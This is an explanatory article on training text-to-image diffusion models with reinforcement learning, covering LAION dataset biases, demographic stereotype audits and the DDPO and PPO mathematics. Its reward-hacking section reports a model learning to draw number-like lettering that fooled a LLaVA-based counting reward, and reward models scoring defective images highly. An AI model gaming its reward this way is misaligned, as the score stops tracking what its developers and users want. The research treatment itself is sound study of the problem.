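# Large-scale reinforcement learning for diffusion models and the biases of web-scale text-image data

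## What is a diffusion model, and what does it mean to train one on rewards?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a computer program that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in many small steps until an image remains. Developers train such models on web-scale data, meaning hundreds of millions or billions of images from the internet, each paired with the text that appeared beside it on the page. The model this training produces, before any further adjustment, is called the base model.

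Training on so much material lets a base model produce an enormous range of images, but the model also picks up the material's faults. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) describe three kinds of problem: images that get the prompt wrong, for instance by muddling how objects relate to each other; images that the people who asked for them find unattractive; and images that repeat or exaggerate social stereotypes. The group, from Pinterest and MIT, tried to correct all three with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical score for each, and is adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. They used millions of prompts, whereas earlier attempts had used a few hundred at most.

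### Adding noise and removing it

The basic recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. To a computer an image is a long list of numbers. Training takes a real image, x₀, and mixes it with Gaussian noise, ε, which is a list of the same length whose entries come at random from a bell curve:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The index t counts noising steps, and aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. With their settings, the factor multiplying the original image is about 0.006 at the last step, so x₁₀₀₀ is almost pure noise. The formula also gives xₜ directly for any t, so training doesn't require computing the steps in between.

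A neural network with adjustable weights θ then receives the noisy image, the step number and the caption c, and predicts the noise that went in. The training loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over images, steps and draws of noise:

L(θ) = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖²

Nobody has to label anything, because the trainer added the noise and knows the right answer.

Generation runs in the opposite direction. The sampler starts with pure noise and uses the network to estimate the noise in it. It subtracts a fraction of that estimate, adds back a little fresh noise, and repeats, leaving out the fresh noise at the final step. The steps have to be small because the network's early estimates are poor. Given almost pure noise, its best estimate of the picture is a blur, an average of all the pictures that might lie underneath. Each step settles a little more of the picture,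 so the next estimate is sharper. The fresh noise also makes each step a random draw with a known probability, which reinforcement learning can use.

Running a large network a thousand times to generate one image is slow. Later samplers take fewer, larger steps along the same schedule. Zhang and colleagues used one of these samplers, DDIM, with 50 steps per image.

### Text and guidance

Most current systems add two other networks to the denoising network. A text encoder, trained beforehand and then frozen, converts the caption into numbers that the denoiser uses at every step. An autoencoder compresses the image, and all the noising and denoising happens on the compressed version. Stable Diffusion 3, described in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), uses this arrangement, as did earlier versions.

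Nearly every system also strengthens the pull of the prompt at sampling time through classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they deleted the caption from a random share of the examples, so one network learned to predict noise both with a caption and without. At each sampling step the program computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

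guided prediction = ε(no caption) + s · [ε(caption) − ε(no caption)]

A scale s of 0 ignores the prompt, and 1 gives the ordinary captioned prediction. Anything above 1 overshoots. Suppose that for one number in the image the network predicts 0.10 without the caption and 0.15 with it. At a scale of 7, the setting in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the sampler uses 0.10 + 7 × 0.05 = 0.45. (Ho and Salimans count their scale from a different zero, so this 7 is a 6 in their notation.)

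Guidance quickly became standard. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's GLIDE and DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the models that adopted it. But guidance reduces variety. On a toy problem with three classes of points, Ho and Salimans showed that stronger guidance of this general kind squeezes each class into a smaller region, away from its neighbours. A user who turns up the guidance scale gets cleaner pictures that look more alike. So even before any training on rewards, the pictures people see from these models are not a faithful sample of what the network learned.

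### Flow matching

Many newer image models replace the noise schedule above with a straight line. In a flow-matching model, time t runs from 0 (the image) to 1 (the noise), and the training example is a plain blend:

xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

The network is trained to predict the velocity along that line, ε − x₀, which is the direction and speed at which the image turns into noise. If a pixel has value 0.8 and its noise draw is −0.4, the velocity is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. At t = 0.25, the blend is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5. Going back from there to t = 0 at that velocity gives 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.8, the original pixel value.

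During generation, the network has no information about which image and which draw of noise belong together. *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* (2026) gives the formula for its best prediction, which is the average velocity over every pairing that could have produced the current blend under the given prompt. This average changes direction as t changes, so the sampler still needs multiple steps to follow it. The sampler solves an ordinary differential equation without adding fresh noise along the way, so the starting noise determines the final image. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which depends on trying alternatives.

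Esser and colleagues compared 61 training recipes and found that the plain straight-line version ranked below the older noise-predicting one. It ranked higher only when they drew more training examples from the middle of the line, where the velocity is hardest to predict.

Noise predictions and velocity predictions can be converted into each other, so diffusion and flow models are closely related, and researchers often use one name for both. *ConceptAttention* (2025) calls Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 diffusion models for convenience, although both are flow models. Work on rewards has also moved to the newer flow formulation. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with this same blend and velocity target.

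### What the loss leaves out

Both losses contain a training image, its caption, some random noise and the network's prediction, but no term for whether anyone would want the image. The only way to lower the error is to predict the training data better, and a network that did this perfectly would generate pictures in the same proportions as the data. If nine in ten photographs captioned "a cup of coffee" showed the cup from above, nine in ten generated cups would too, even though the prompts didn't specify the angle. That would be harmless, but it is an example of an implicit bias, a regularity the network picks up from the data and reproduces without being prompted to.

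Captions limit what a prompt can fix. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of file size. People rarely mention file size in captions, so a model trained on them can't learn to connect a request for a certain file size with images that meet it. They also point out that attempts to maximize the likelihood of the training data more strictly have often made images look worse.

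Some direct evidence suggests that people don't necessarily prefer image generators whose output more closely resembles real images. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) ranked six generators by human votes and compared the ranking with the one from FID, a standard measure of how closely the statistics of generated images match those of real ones. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.09. Six models is a small sample, the researchers did the voting themselves, and the FID scores came from a different set of prompts, so the result is suggestive at best, though it fits what we would expect from the loss.

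### Rewards, and where they come from

The alternative is to write down what one wants as a function. A reward r(x₀, c) takes a finished image and its prompt and returns one number. Training then looks for the weights θ that make the average reward as high as possible:

J(θ) = average of r(x₀, c), over prompts c from a chosen collection and images x₀ that the model itself generates for them

Zhang et al. and Black et al. both state their goal this way. The formula no longer includes real images. The trainer chooses the prompts and the reward, and the model generates the images.

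Some rewards are easy to compute. Black and colleagues used the image's JPEG file size, which needs no human judgement. Whether people like an image is harder to measure, because nobody can grade millions of pictures while a model trains. Researchers usually substitute a preference model, which is a reward model fitted to people's choices between images. In *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), for example, a user types a prompt, sees two pictures and picks one.

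A choice says which image won, and the preference model has to turn many such choices into scores. The bridge is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and that *FestDPO* (2026) still takes as its starting point. The probability that people prefer image A to image B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose four people compare A and B, and three choose A. The fit should find the score difference d that makes these four choices most probable, which means minimising the average of −log P(the choice each person made). With equal scores, d = 0, the formula predicts an even split and the average loss is 0.69. At d = 3 it predicts that 95% of people choose A, and the loss rises to 0.80 because the one choice of B was given a probability of only 5%. The loss is lowest, at 0.56, when d = 1.10 and the predicted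 share matches the actual 75%. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 1.10 and 0 fit as well as 6.10 and 5.

In practice, the scores come from a network that takes the prompt and the image as input. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the same loss across all the pairs at once, so it can also score images nobody has judged. Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward this way on 136,892 comparisons. On held-out pairs, it picked the image the annotator had preferred 65.1% of the time, compared with 54.8% for CLIP, an older model that measures how well a picture matches a text, and 50% for random guessing. Two annotators agreed with each other only about 65% of the time, so ImageReward predicts a person's choice roughly as well as another person does. However, its single score averages over considerable disagreement about what a good picture is.

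### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers also use supervised fine-tuning, which continues training with the ordinary denoising loss on a collection of attractive, accurate, balanced images. This teaches the model to imitate those images but never penalizes mistakes in its own outputs. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own samples, so training corrects the mistakes it habitually makes. The method needs only the score and never has to differentiate the function that produced it, so the score can come from a file size, an object detector or a count of faces. Some methods fall in between, such as generating images and fine-tuning on the best of them. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, object that selecting good outputs helps only where the model already produces them often enough. The objection is a good one, but it partly applies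 to reinforcement learning too, since a picture that the model never draws can't earn a reward. Repeated updates can, however, make a rare success more common and then build on it.

### Reward hacking

Training on a reward optimizes a score that stands in for what people want. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises without the improvement it was meant to measure. Black (2023) describes an example in *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account of his group's work. The prompts asked for a certain number of animals, and the reward came from LLaVA, a model that describes pictures in words. Over the course of training, the images came to contain lettering that loosely resembled the requested number. LLaVA misread this as the correct count, so the score rose even though the number of animals was still wrong.

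Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the idea. Their definition is stricter, requiring that pursuing the stand-in lead to poor results on the true goal. They call a stand-in unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They proved that, across every possible way a model could behave, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant and therefore useless. This gives trainers a reason to limit how far the model moves. *FestDPO* gives the standard objective, which subtracts a penalty for departing from a reference model. Zhang and colleagues instead kept mixing the original denoising loss into the training.

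Real reward models can score a visibly defective image above a clean one. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, an image generator that is not a diffusion model, on several common rewards. With every reward, the model produced warped tennis rackets and duplicated limbs. The researchers then tested reward models on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with similar visible defects. HPS, a widely used preference model, scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance. A popular aesthetic score did so in 84, worse than chance. ImageReward, the preference model that Zhang and colleagues trained against, was the best of the eight existing rewards, but it still scored the defective image higher in 62 pairs and tied in 7.

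## What biases do web-scale text-image pairs leave in image models?

Companies such as OpenAI and Google have published little about the images they used to train their models. But Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, so researchers can compare its training images with the images it generates. Much of the evidence on how web data biases image models therefore comes from LAION and the models trained on it.

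### How LAION-5B came together

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built LAION-5B from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched the code of each page for images with alt text, the written description that browsers show when an image can't load, screen readers speak aloud to blind users, and search engines index. They downloaded the images and dropped any pair with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data. This left about 50 billion pairs, and in many of them the text had little to do with the picture.

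The group filtered the pairs with OpenAI's CLIP, which turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers, or vectors. CLIP was trained to make the vectors of a matching pair point in the same direction. The cosine of the angle between the vectors is the matching score, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The group deleted English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26, which removed about 90% of the total. That left 2.32 billion pairs in English, 2.26 billion in other languages and 1.27 billion whose language the software couldn't identify and whose text often named a product or place. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that the same kind of filter was the main step in building DataComp, another large collection.

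LAION also offered a subset of 120 million images, about 2% of the whole, that a linear model rated as attractive based on their CLIP embeddings. Stable Diffusion's developers used this subset together with the English pairs and a high-resolution subset.

Requiring alt text probably favours pages whose owners have a reason to write it, such as shops that want to appear in search results. Schuhmann and colleagues concede that alt text is sometimes search-engine spam or an incoherent list of keywords, and that filtering with CLIP passes on CLIP's own flaws. They also say the small version of CLIP they used probably kept some mismatched pairs and threw out some good ones. The filter's cut-off is a judgement call. For the earlier *LAION-400M* (2021), the builders set it at 0.3 after looking at examples.

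*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) shows that CLIP tends to give a high score to an image that has the caption's words printed on it, so a book cover or poster can pass a filter based on CLIP scores just because of its lettering. The researchers removed every image with detectable text from LAION's English pairs, filtered the rest more strictly and trained a new CLIP on the 107 million pairs that remained. The new model performed well without the bias towards printed text, which suggests the bias came from the data.

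The aesthetic filter narrows the data further. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that LAION's aesthetic formula ignores the text. It can therefore favour an attractive picture with a useless caption over a plain picture with an accurate one. The paper also found demographic biases in models of human preference.

### Images that miss the prompt

Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of fault in image models: poor fidelity to the prompt, mismatch with human taste, and social stereotypes. These faults probably have different causes in the web-scale text-image data.

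Captions are the main suspected cause of poor fidelity. In LAION-5B searches reported by Schuhmann and colleagues, the top result for a dog rolling in the snow at sunset had the caption "sun snow dog", and the top result for an armchair that looks like an apple had "Green Apple Chair". Both captions name the things in the picture but leave out how they relate. Millions of captions like these give a model many examples linking "dog" to dogs, but far fewer linking "behind" to an arrangement or "rolling" to a movement.

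CLIP may make this worse. Schuhmann and colleagues mention BASIC, a model similar to CLIP, whose developers reduced 5 billion of their 6.6 billion captions to lists of the form "class 1 and class 2 and class 3". The model still recognized objects very well. If lists of nouns are enough to train a good matcher, there is little reason to expect a matching score to favour captions that spell out relations. The first Stable Diffusion models also used CLIP's text encoder to read prompts, so some of the confusion may arise before denoising starts.

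One way to test this explanation is to keep the images and improve the captions. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) did this with images from Re-LAION-5B, a version of LAION-5B with links to suspected child sexual abuse material removed. It reports that models followed prompts more closely when the captions had a consistent structure. This supports the idea that captions cause part of the problem, but it doesn't show how much comes from missing spatial relations rather than from captions that are vague or wrong in other ways.

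### Images people find unappealing

The proposed cause of unattractive output is that many web images are unattractive and the training loss does not favor the better ones. Of the 413 million pairs in *LAION-400M*, only 67 million had images at least 512 pixels both high and wide, the size at which Stable Diffusion 2 generates pictures in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Watermarks were common enough that the LAION-5B team built a detector for them. Duplicates also skew training, because a picture that appears a thousand times has a thousand times the weight in the loss, regardless of its quality. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of about 700 million duplicates in the English part of LAION-5B, nearly 30% of it.

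These facts make the explanation plausible, but they don't show how much each defect contributes. Cleaning the data can't fully solve the problem, because somebody has to define what counts as attractive. The aesthetic subset was an early attempt to define it, made before training rather than after. It applied one formula to every kind of image, and people disagree a good deal about which picture is better, as the annotators for ImageReward did.

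### Images that repeat stereotypes

The evidence on depictions of people is much more detailed. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled people across the whole dataset. An object detector found 199.9 million people large enough to classify, in 107.5 million images, and a second model assigned each a perceived gender and race. About 42% appeared to be men and 35% women, with the rest unclear or mixed. About 28% appeared white, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. More than half showed no clear sign of race.

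The labels describe appearance, not identity, and race is hard to judge from a photograph. On a sample of 648 images, the model agreed with human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.64) almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other (0.65). A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

The captions are skewed too. The group selected captions containing any of 63 crime-related words and compared the people in those images with the collection as a whole. The share of men was 57% higher than expected, that of Black people 51% higher, and that of people who looked Middle Eastern 206% higher, or about triple. The shares of white and East Asian people were each 22% lower. Among captions with any emotional tone, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% for women and 40% for Middle Eastern people. News photographs may account for some of this, since weapons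 and the military were among the topics most closely tied to Middle Eastern men, but a denoising network cannot distinguish a news archive from a fair sample of a population.

Captions also omit information unevenly, because people tend to mention a person's group when they find it unusual. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) looked at LAION captions that mention an occupation. For pictures of mechanics, 68% of captions stated the person's gender when the mechanic was female, compared with 30% when the mechanic was male.

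Suppose that 20 of 100 mechanics in the data are women. At those rates, about 6 of the women and 56 of the men have captions that don't mention gender. Women are then 20% of all the mechanics but only about 10% of those with such captions. The prompt "a mechanic" doesn't mention gender either, so a model that fits the data without error can still draw a smaller share of women than the data contains.

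A larger dataset doesn't necessarily contain a smaller share of harmful material. Birhane and colleagues compared alt text from LAION-400M with alt text from the 2-billion-pair English part of LAION-5B. They sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller collection and 12.8 million from the larger, and used software to estimate the probability that each was hateful, targeted at a group or aggressive. The rate of such content was nearly 12% higher in the larger collection. Hateful text made up at most about 0.6% of captions in the smaller collection and 0.7% in the larger, but 0.7% of 2.3 billion is about 16 million captions.

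The group suggests two reasons for the increase. LAION may have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl as it expanded, and it had lowered the CLIP cut-off for English from 0.3 to 0.28. They didn't test which mattered. Their comparison also covers only text, so it doesn't show how much hateful captions affect the images a model generates.

### Auditing the models

Audits of the models themselves began soon after Stable Diffusion's release. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues generated 100 images for each of several short prompts, such as "a photo of the face of a software developer". They used CLIP to assign each face to the closest of a few demographic groups. CLIP classified 99% of the software developers as white, while 56% of American software developers described themselves as white. It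 classified every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant as female.

The model's biases also affected objects. When a prompt asked for a front door without naming a place, 99% of the results were closer to the model's North American front doors than to those of any other continent. Rewording the prompt didn't always correct a bias. A request for "a white poor person" still produced mostly people with dark skin. DALL·E showed a range of skin tones for occupations, apparently because OpenAI had added safeguards, but when asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, it showed her listening to someone else.

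The exact percentages should be treated as approximate, because Bianchi and colleagues had CLIP choose among only three racial categories, and CLIP is also a component of the model they tested, so it may share that model's biases. The gaps are too large for this alone to explain, and a separate audit found similar biases. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) starts from the problem that generated people have no real gender or ethnicity for a classifier to get right. It found too much whiteness and masculinity in more than 96,000 images from DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, and all three systems under-represented marginalized groups to varying degrees.

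Results for race vary more from study to study. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) examined generated portraits of people in various occupations and found that Black people appeared in 9% of Midjourney's portraits, 5% of Stable Diffusion's and 2% of DALL·E 2's, compared with 12.6% of American workers. However, more than half of Stable Diffusion's portraits showed people classified as Asian, which is hard to reconcile with a simple default to whiteness. Differences in prompts, model versions or classifiers could explain such conflicting results, so a figure for one model and one prompt shouldn't be generalized to all image models.

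All of these systems are now old. The largest later audit, *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), covers two versions of Flux and three of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, the leading open models when the study began. The group wrote 3,217 prompts about activities, places, objects and occupations that didn't mention gender, and generated 200 images per prompt with each model. After removing images with no recognizable person, or with both men and women, they had 2.29 million. The program they used to identify gender had been right on 228 of 229 test photographs.

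The models mostly drew men unless the prompt suggested something stereotypically feminine. Women appeared in about 88% of images of baby care and 96% of images of nursing jobs, but only 3% of images of lawn mowing and 1% of images of construction jobs. They appeared in 24% of images for prompts about money in general. The order of the prompts by share of women was much the same for all five models, and the larger models were not noticeably less biased.

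Girrbach and colleagues also compared the gender balance in generated images of 365 occupations with US workforce statistics. Flux exaggerated the majority in 161 of the 187 occupations in which most workers are men, and in 108 of the 178 in which most are women. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium exaggerated the male majority in 153 occupations, but it exaggerated the female majority in only 73 and reduced it in 105. It therefore seems to have a general tilt towards men as well as occupational stereotypes, because a model that only inflated existing majorities would do so similarly for men and women.

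Fixed lists of prompts can only find the biases that somebody thought to look for. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) uses a program to write neutrally worded prompts that skew the images towards one gender or race. Prompts about playing music produced images of mostly male people. Adding the colour pink, a child or reading to a scene shifted the images towards women. Because the program deliberately searches for biased cases, its results show that a bias exists, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

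These later studies mostly cover open models, and Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 date from 2024. The studies provide little evidence about the commercial systems of late 2026, whose developers can add safeguards around the model, as OpenAI did with DALL·E.

### Do models amplify the bias in their data?

Researchers often say that image models amplify bias, but they don't all use the same baseline. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, object that Bianchi and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion's images with labour statistics. That comparison shows that the images are more skewed than the workforce, but it can't show whether the model added the extra skew or copied it from the web. If the model copied it, fixing the bias means changing the data.

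The LAION-400M study shows that the gender balance of generated images closely follows that of the data. For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", Girrbach and colleagues calculated the share of women among the images whose captions used the word. They measured the same share in pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 generated for the word. A linear fit between the two shares accounted for about 64% of the variation between words in the models' output. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the images showed people who weren't white.

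A close fit doesn't rule out amplification, however. If a model doubled every imbalance in its data, a straight line would fit perfectly. To detect amplification, one has to compare the sizes of the imbalances. Seshadri and colleagues did this for 62 occupations. With G as the percentage of women in the generated images and T as the percentage in the training images, they define

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

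In their example, 25% of the engineers in the training data are women, but only 10% of those in the generated images are. Amplification is the difference in how far each share is from 50%, which is 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. Among the training images whose captions, like the prompt, don't mention gender, only 10% of the engineers are women, so amplification relative to those images is 40 − 40 = 0.

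The full experiment used four short prompts, such as "a photo of the face of an engineer", and 500 images per prompt and occupation. The researchers first compared these with a random sample of training images whose captions named the occupation. Then they narrowed the comparison to captions that were more like the prompts, and finally they used the training captions themselves as prompts. The average amplification for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was:

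| Training images used for comparison | Prompts | Amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | Short test prompts | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | Short test prompts | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | Short test prompts | 6.76 |
| Most similar captions, without gender words | Short test prompts | 4.35 |
| Any caption naming the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |
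| Captions without gender words | The captions themselves | 2.05 |

This is the paradox in the title, since a model that learns to fit its data shouldn't exaggerate it. Most of the apparent exaggeration disappears in like-for-like comparisons. The 0.68 figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because more than half of the captions state a gender and the model nearly always draws that gender. The 2.05 figure for captions without gender words is a better test, and it is small but significantly different from zero statistically.

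Amplification also depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. When captions and prompts were matched most closely, it was 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" someone and 8.72 for "a portrait photo of" them. Portraits of attorneys showed mostly men, while photos of attorneys at work showed mostly women. The study leaves most of the 8.72 points unexplained. It also excluded occupations whose majority gender differed between the data and the output, so it doesn't cover every way a model can depart from its data.

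The result changes the explanation for the skew but makes little difference to users, who type short prompts and, in the example above, still get men for nine out of ten engineers. Much of the skew comes from the habit of naming a person's gender only when it seems unusual, so Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people actually write.

### The effect of the sampler

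Seshadri and colleagues treated the model as fixed, whereas Roos and colleagues varied how they drew images from the same trained network. They began with artificial data so that they knew the true level of bias. In one set of handwritten digits, for instance, 90% of the examples of each digit had the same background colour. The generated digits had their usual colour less than 90% of the time with weak classifier-free guidance and few steps, but more than 90% of the time with strong guidance. The same network could therefore reduce or amplify the bias in its data, depending on how images were drawn from it. The amplification fits with the fact that guidance reduces variety by pushing images towards what is typical of the prompt.

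Adding fresh noise in the middle of sampling made the bias stronger, although the researchers had expected extra randomness to bring out rarer images. Noise added early or late made no difference. They tentatively suggest that most paths from noise to image lead to a typical result, so a random jump from one path to another is likely to end in a typical image.

They also tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", using between 6 and 250 sampling steps. The share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the steps increased, so the share of women fell from about one in twenty to about one in eighty. Scores from HPS, the preference model, levelled off early, while the share of men kept rising. For this one prompt and occupation, changing the number of steps changed the bias but didn't remove it. The experiment doesn't show whether Stable Diffusion amplifies the bias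 in LAION, because the group didn't measure the share of men among comparable lawyers there.

The amount of bias in an image model's output therefore depends partly on its sampling settings. Zhang and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion 2, so the skin-tone skew they set out to correct depends on both that network and the settings they used. A fair test of such a correction has to use the same settings before and after training. Otherwise, a difference caused by the sampler could be mistaken for an effect of the reward.

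## How can image denoising be trained by reinforcement learning?

A reward model scores a finished image, but a diffusion model builds that image over dozens of steps, and training has to change those steps. In May 2023 two groups independently published nearly the same solution, which treats denoising as a series of decisions. Black and colleagues called theirs denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) added a penalty for diverging from the base model. Both drew on an earlier method by Ying Fan and Kangwook Lee, who had used it to make generated images more like the training data.

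### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each moment the task is in some state. A policy sets the probability of each possible action, the action leads to a new state, and rewards may arrive along the way. In image generation:

- The state is the prompt c, the step number t and the current noisy image xₜ.
- The action is the next, slightly less noisy image, xₜ₋₁.
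- The policy is the denoising step itself, p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c), where θ stands for the network's weights.
- The reward is r(x₀, c) after the last step and 0 before that.

The first state is pure noise. After that, the next state is simply the image just drawn, with the step number reduced by one, so all the remaining randomness lies in the policy. The policy is a Gaussian distribution. From the noisy image and the network's estimate of the noise, the sampler computes a mean μ_θ and then adds fresh noise z with a standard deviation σₜ:

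xₜ₋₁ = μ_θ(xₜ, t, c) + σₜ · z

The schedule fixes σₜ in advance, so training changes only the mean.

The mean used in training has to come from the same calculation that generates the images, including classifier-free guidance. Black and colleagues first trained only the prediction made with the caption, and after one round the results quickly got worse. They suspected that each update left the guidance scale poorly suited to the changed network, which then produced worse images for the next round of training. Using the guided prediction in both training and sampling solved the problem.

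### Why a step is easier than an image

A simpler approach would treat the whole image as a single action and raise the probability of images with high rewards. But that probability has no usable formula. Many routes lead from noise to the same picture, and the probability of the picture adds up all of them:

p_θ(x₀ | c) = ∫ p(x_T) · p_θ(x_T₋₁ | x_T, c) · … · p_θ(x₀ | x₁, c) dx₁ … dx_T

Stable Diffusion's autoencoder compresses a 512 by 512 pixel image to 16,384 numbers. With 50 steps, the integral runs over about 820,000 variables, and a neural network sets the mean at every step, so nobody can solve it on paper or compute it directly.

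The probability of a single step is easy by comparison. The sampler knows the mean and the standard deviation, so for each number in the compressed image the log-probability is

log p = −(xₜ₋₁ − μ_θ)² / (2σₜ²) − log σₜ − ½ log 2π

and the log-probability of the whole step is the sum over all the numbers.

Black and colleagues compared DDPO with reward-weighted regression, which doesn't use the individual denoising steps. It generates images and continues the ordinary denoising training on them, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. The denoising loss comes from a bound on the image's probability rather than the probability itself. The weighting also only approximately maximizes the reward, according to their plain-language account.

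### The policy gradient

The goal is to increase J, the average reward of the images the model generates. The probability of a complete path from noise to image is the probability of the starting noise multiplied by the probabilities of all the steps. Changing the weights θ makes some paths more likely and others less. For any probability p, the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p. The logarithm turns the product of steps into a sum, and the starting noise drops out because the network has no influence on it. This leaves

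∇J = average of r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇ log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

This is the REINFORCE formula, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The average is over paths that the current model generates, so a trainer can estimate it from a batch of images without solving the integral. The reward is only a multiplier, so the trainer doesn't have to differentiate it.

When p is Gaussian, the gradient of log p with respect to the mean is (xₜ₋₁ − μ_θ) / σₜ². For a single number with a mean of 0.50, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a sampled value of 0.60, the gradient is 0.10 / 0.01 = 10. A positive reward therefore raises the mean towards 0.60, and a negative one lowers it. Over many samples, the mean moves towards the sampled values that tended to come before good images.

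This estimate is very noisy. The same reward multiplies all 50 steps, including those that didn't affect the image's quality. If every reward is positive, even the worst image in a batch trains the model to make more images like it. Subtracting a baseline from the reward helps with both problems. The difference, usually divided by a standard deviation, is called the advantage. A baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled action leaves the average gradient unchanged but can make individual estimates much less noisy.

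Black and colleagues kept a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt. This works for a short, fixed list of prompts, but not for the millions that Zhang and colleagues later used. In some of their experiments, Fan and colleagues trained a second network to predict the final reward from a partly denoised image, and used its prediction as a baseline. Using this baseline raised the final ImageReward score for the prompt "A dog on the moon" from 0.86 to 1.51.

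Another option is to generate several images per prompt and compare each image's score with the average score of the others. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) uses this average as the baseline in its method, LOOP. If four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the last has a baseline of 0.4 and an advantage of 0.4. LOOP learns more from each training prompt but must generate several images for each one.

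### Reusing old samples

REINFORCE requires samples from the current model. After a single update the weights have changed, and the batch is out of date. That is wasteful because each image takes 50 steps to generate. Importance sampling allows further updates by reweighting the old samples according to how much more or less likely the new model is to take the same step:

wₜ = p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) / p_old(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

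Suppose an update moves the mean in the example from 0.50 to 0.51, while the standard deviation stays at 0.1. The sample was 0.60, so its distance from the mean falls from 0.10 to 0.09. The constants cancel, and the ratio is

w = exp[(0.10² − 0.09²) / (2 × 0.1²)] = exp(0.095) ≈ 1.10

The new model is about 10% more likely to draw a value near 0.60, so the sample gets 10% more weight. Samples below the old mean would get less weight.

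Reweighting a path exactly requires multiplying the ratios of all its steps. Fifty ratios of 1.10 would multiply to more than 100, and a few extreme paths would dominate the average. DDPO instead uses each step's own ratio. This is a reasonable approximation only while the old and new models are similar, so the trainer has to discourage large changes to the model.

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, does this by clipping the ratio. For an advantage A and a clip range ε, the objective is

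average of Σₜ min[wₜ · A, clip(wₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A]

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. Take the ratio of 1.10, an advantage of 1 and a clip range of 0.05. The unclipped term is 1.10 and the clipped term is 1.05, so the objective uses 1.05. Raising the ratio further wouldn't increase that value, so this step no longer contributes a gradient.

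With an advantage of −1, the two terms are −1.10 and −1.05. The minimum is −1.10, the unclipped term, so the gradient remains and pushes the probability back down. Clipping therefore removes the gradient when a change in the right direction has gone far enough, but keeps it when a change in the wrong direction needs to be undone. It doesn't strictly limit how far the model can move, because other samples can keep shifting the same weights.

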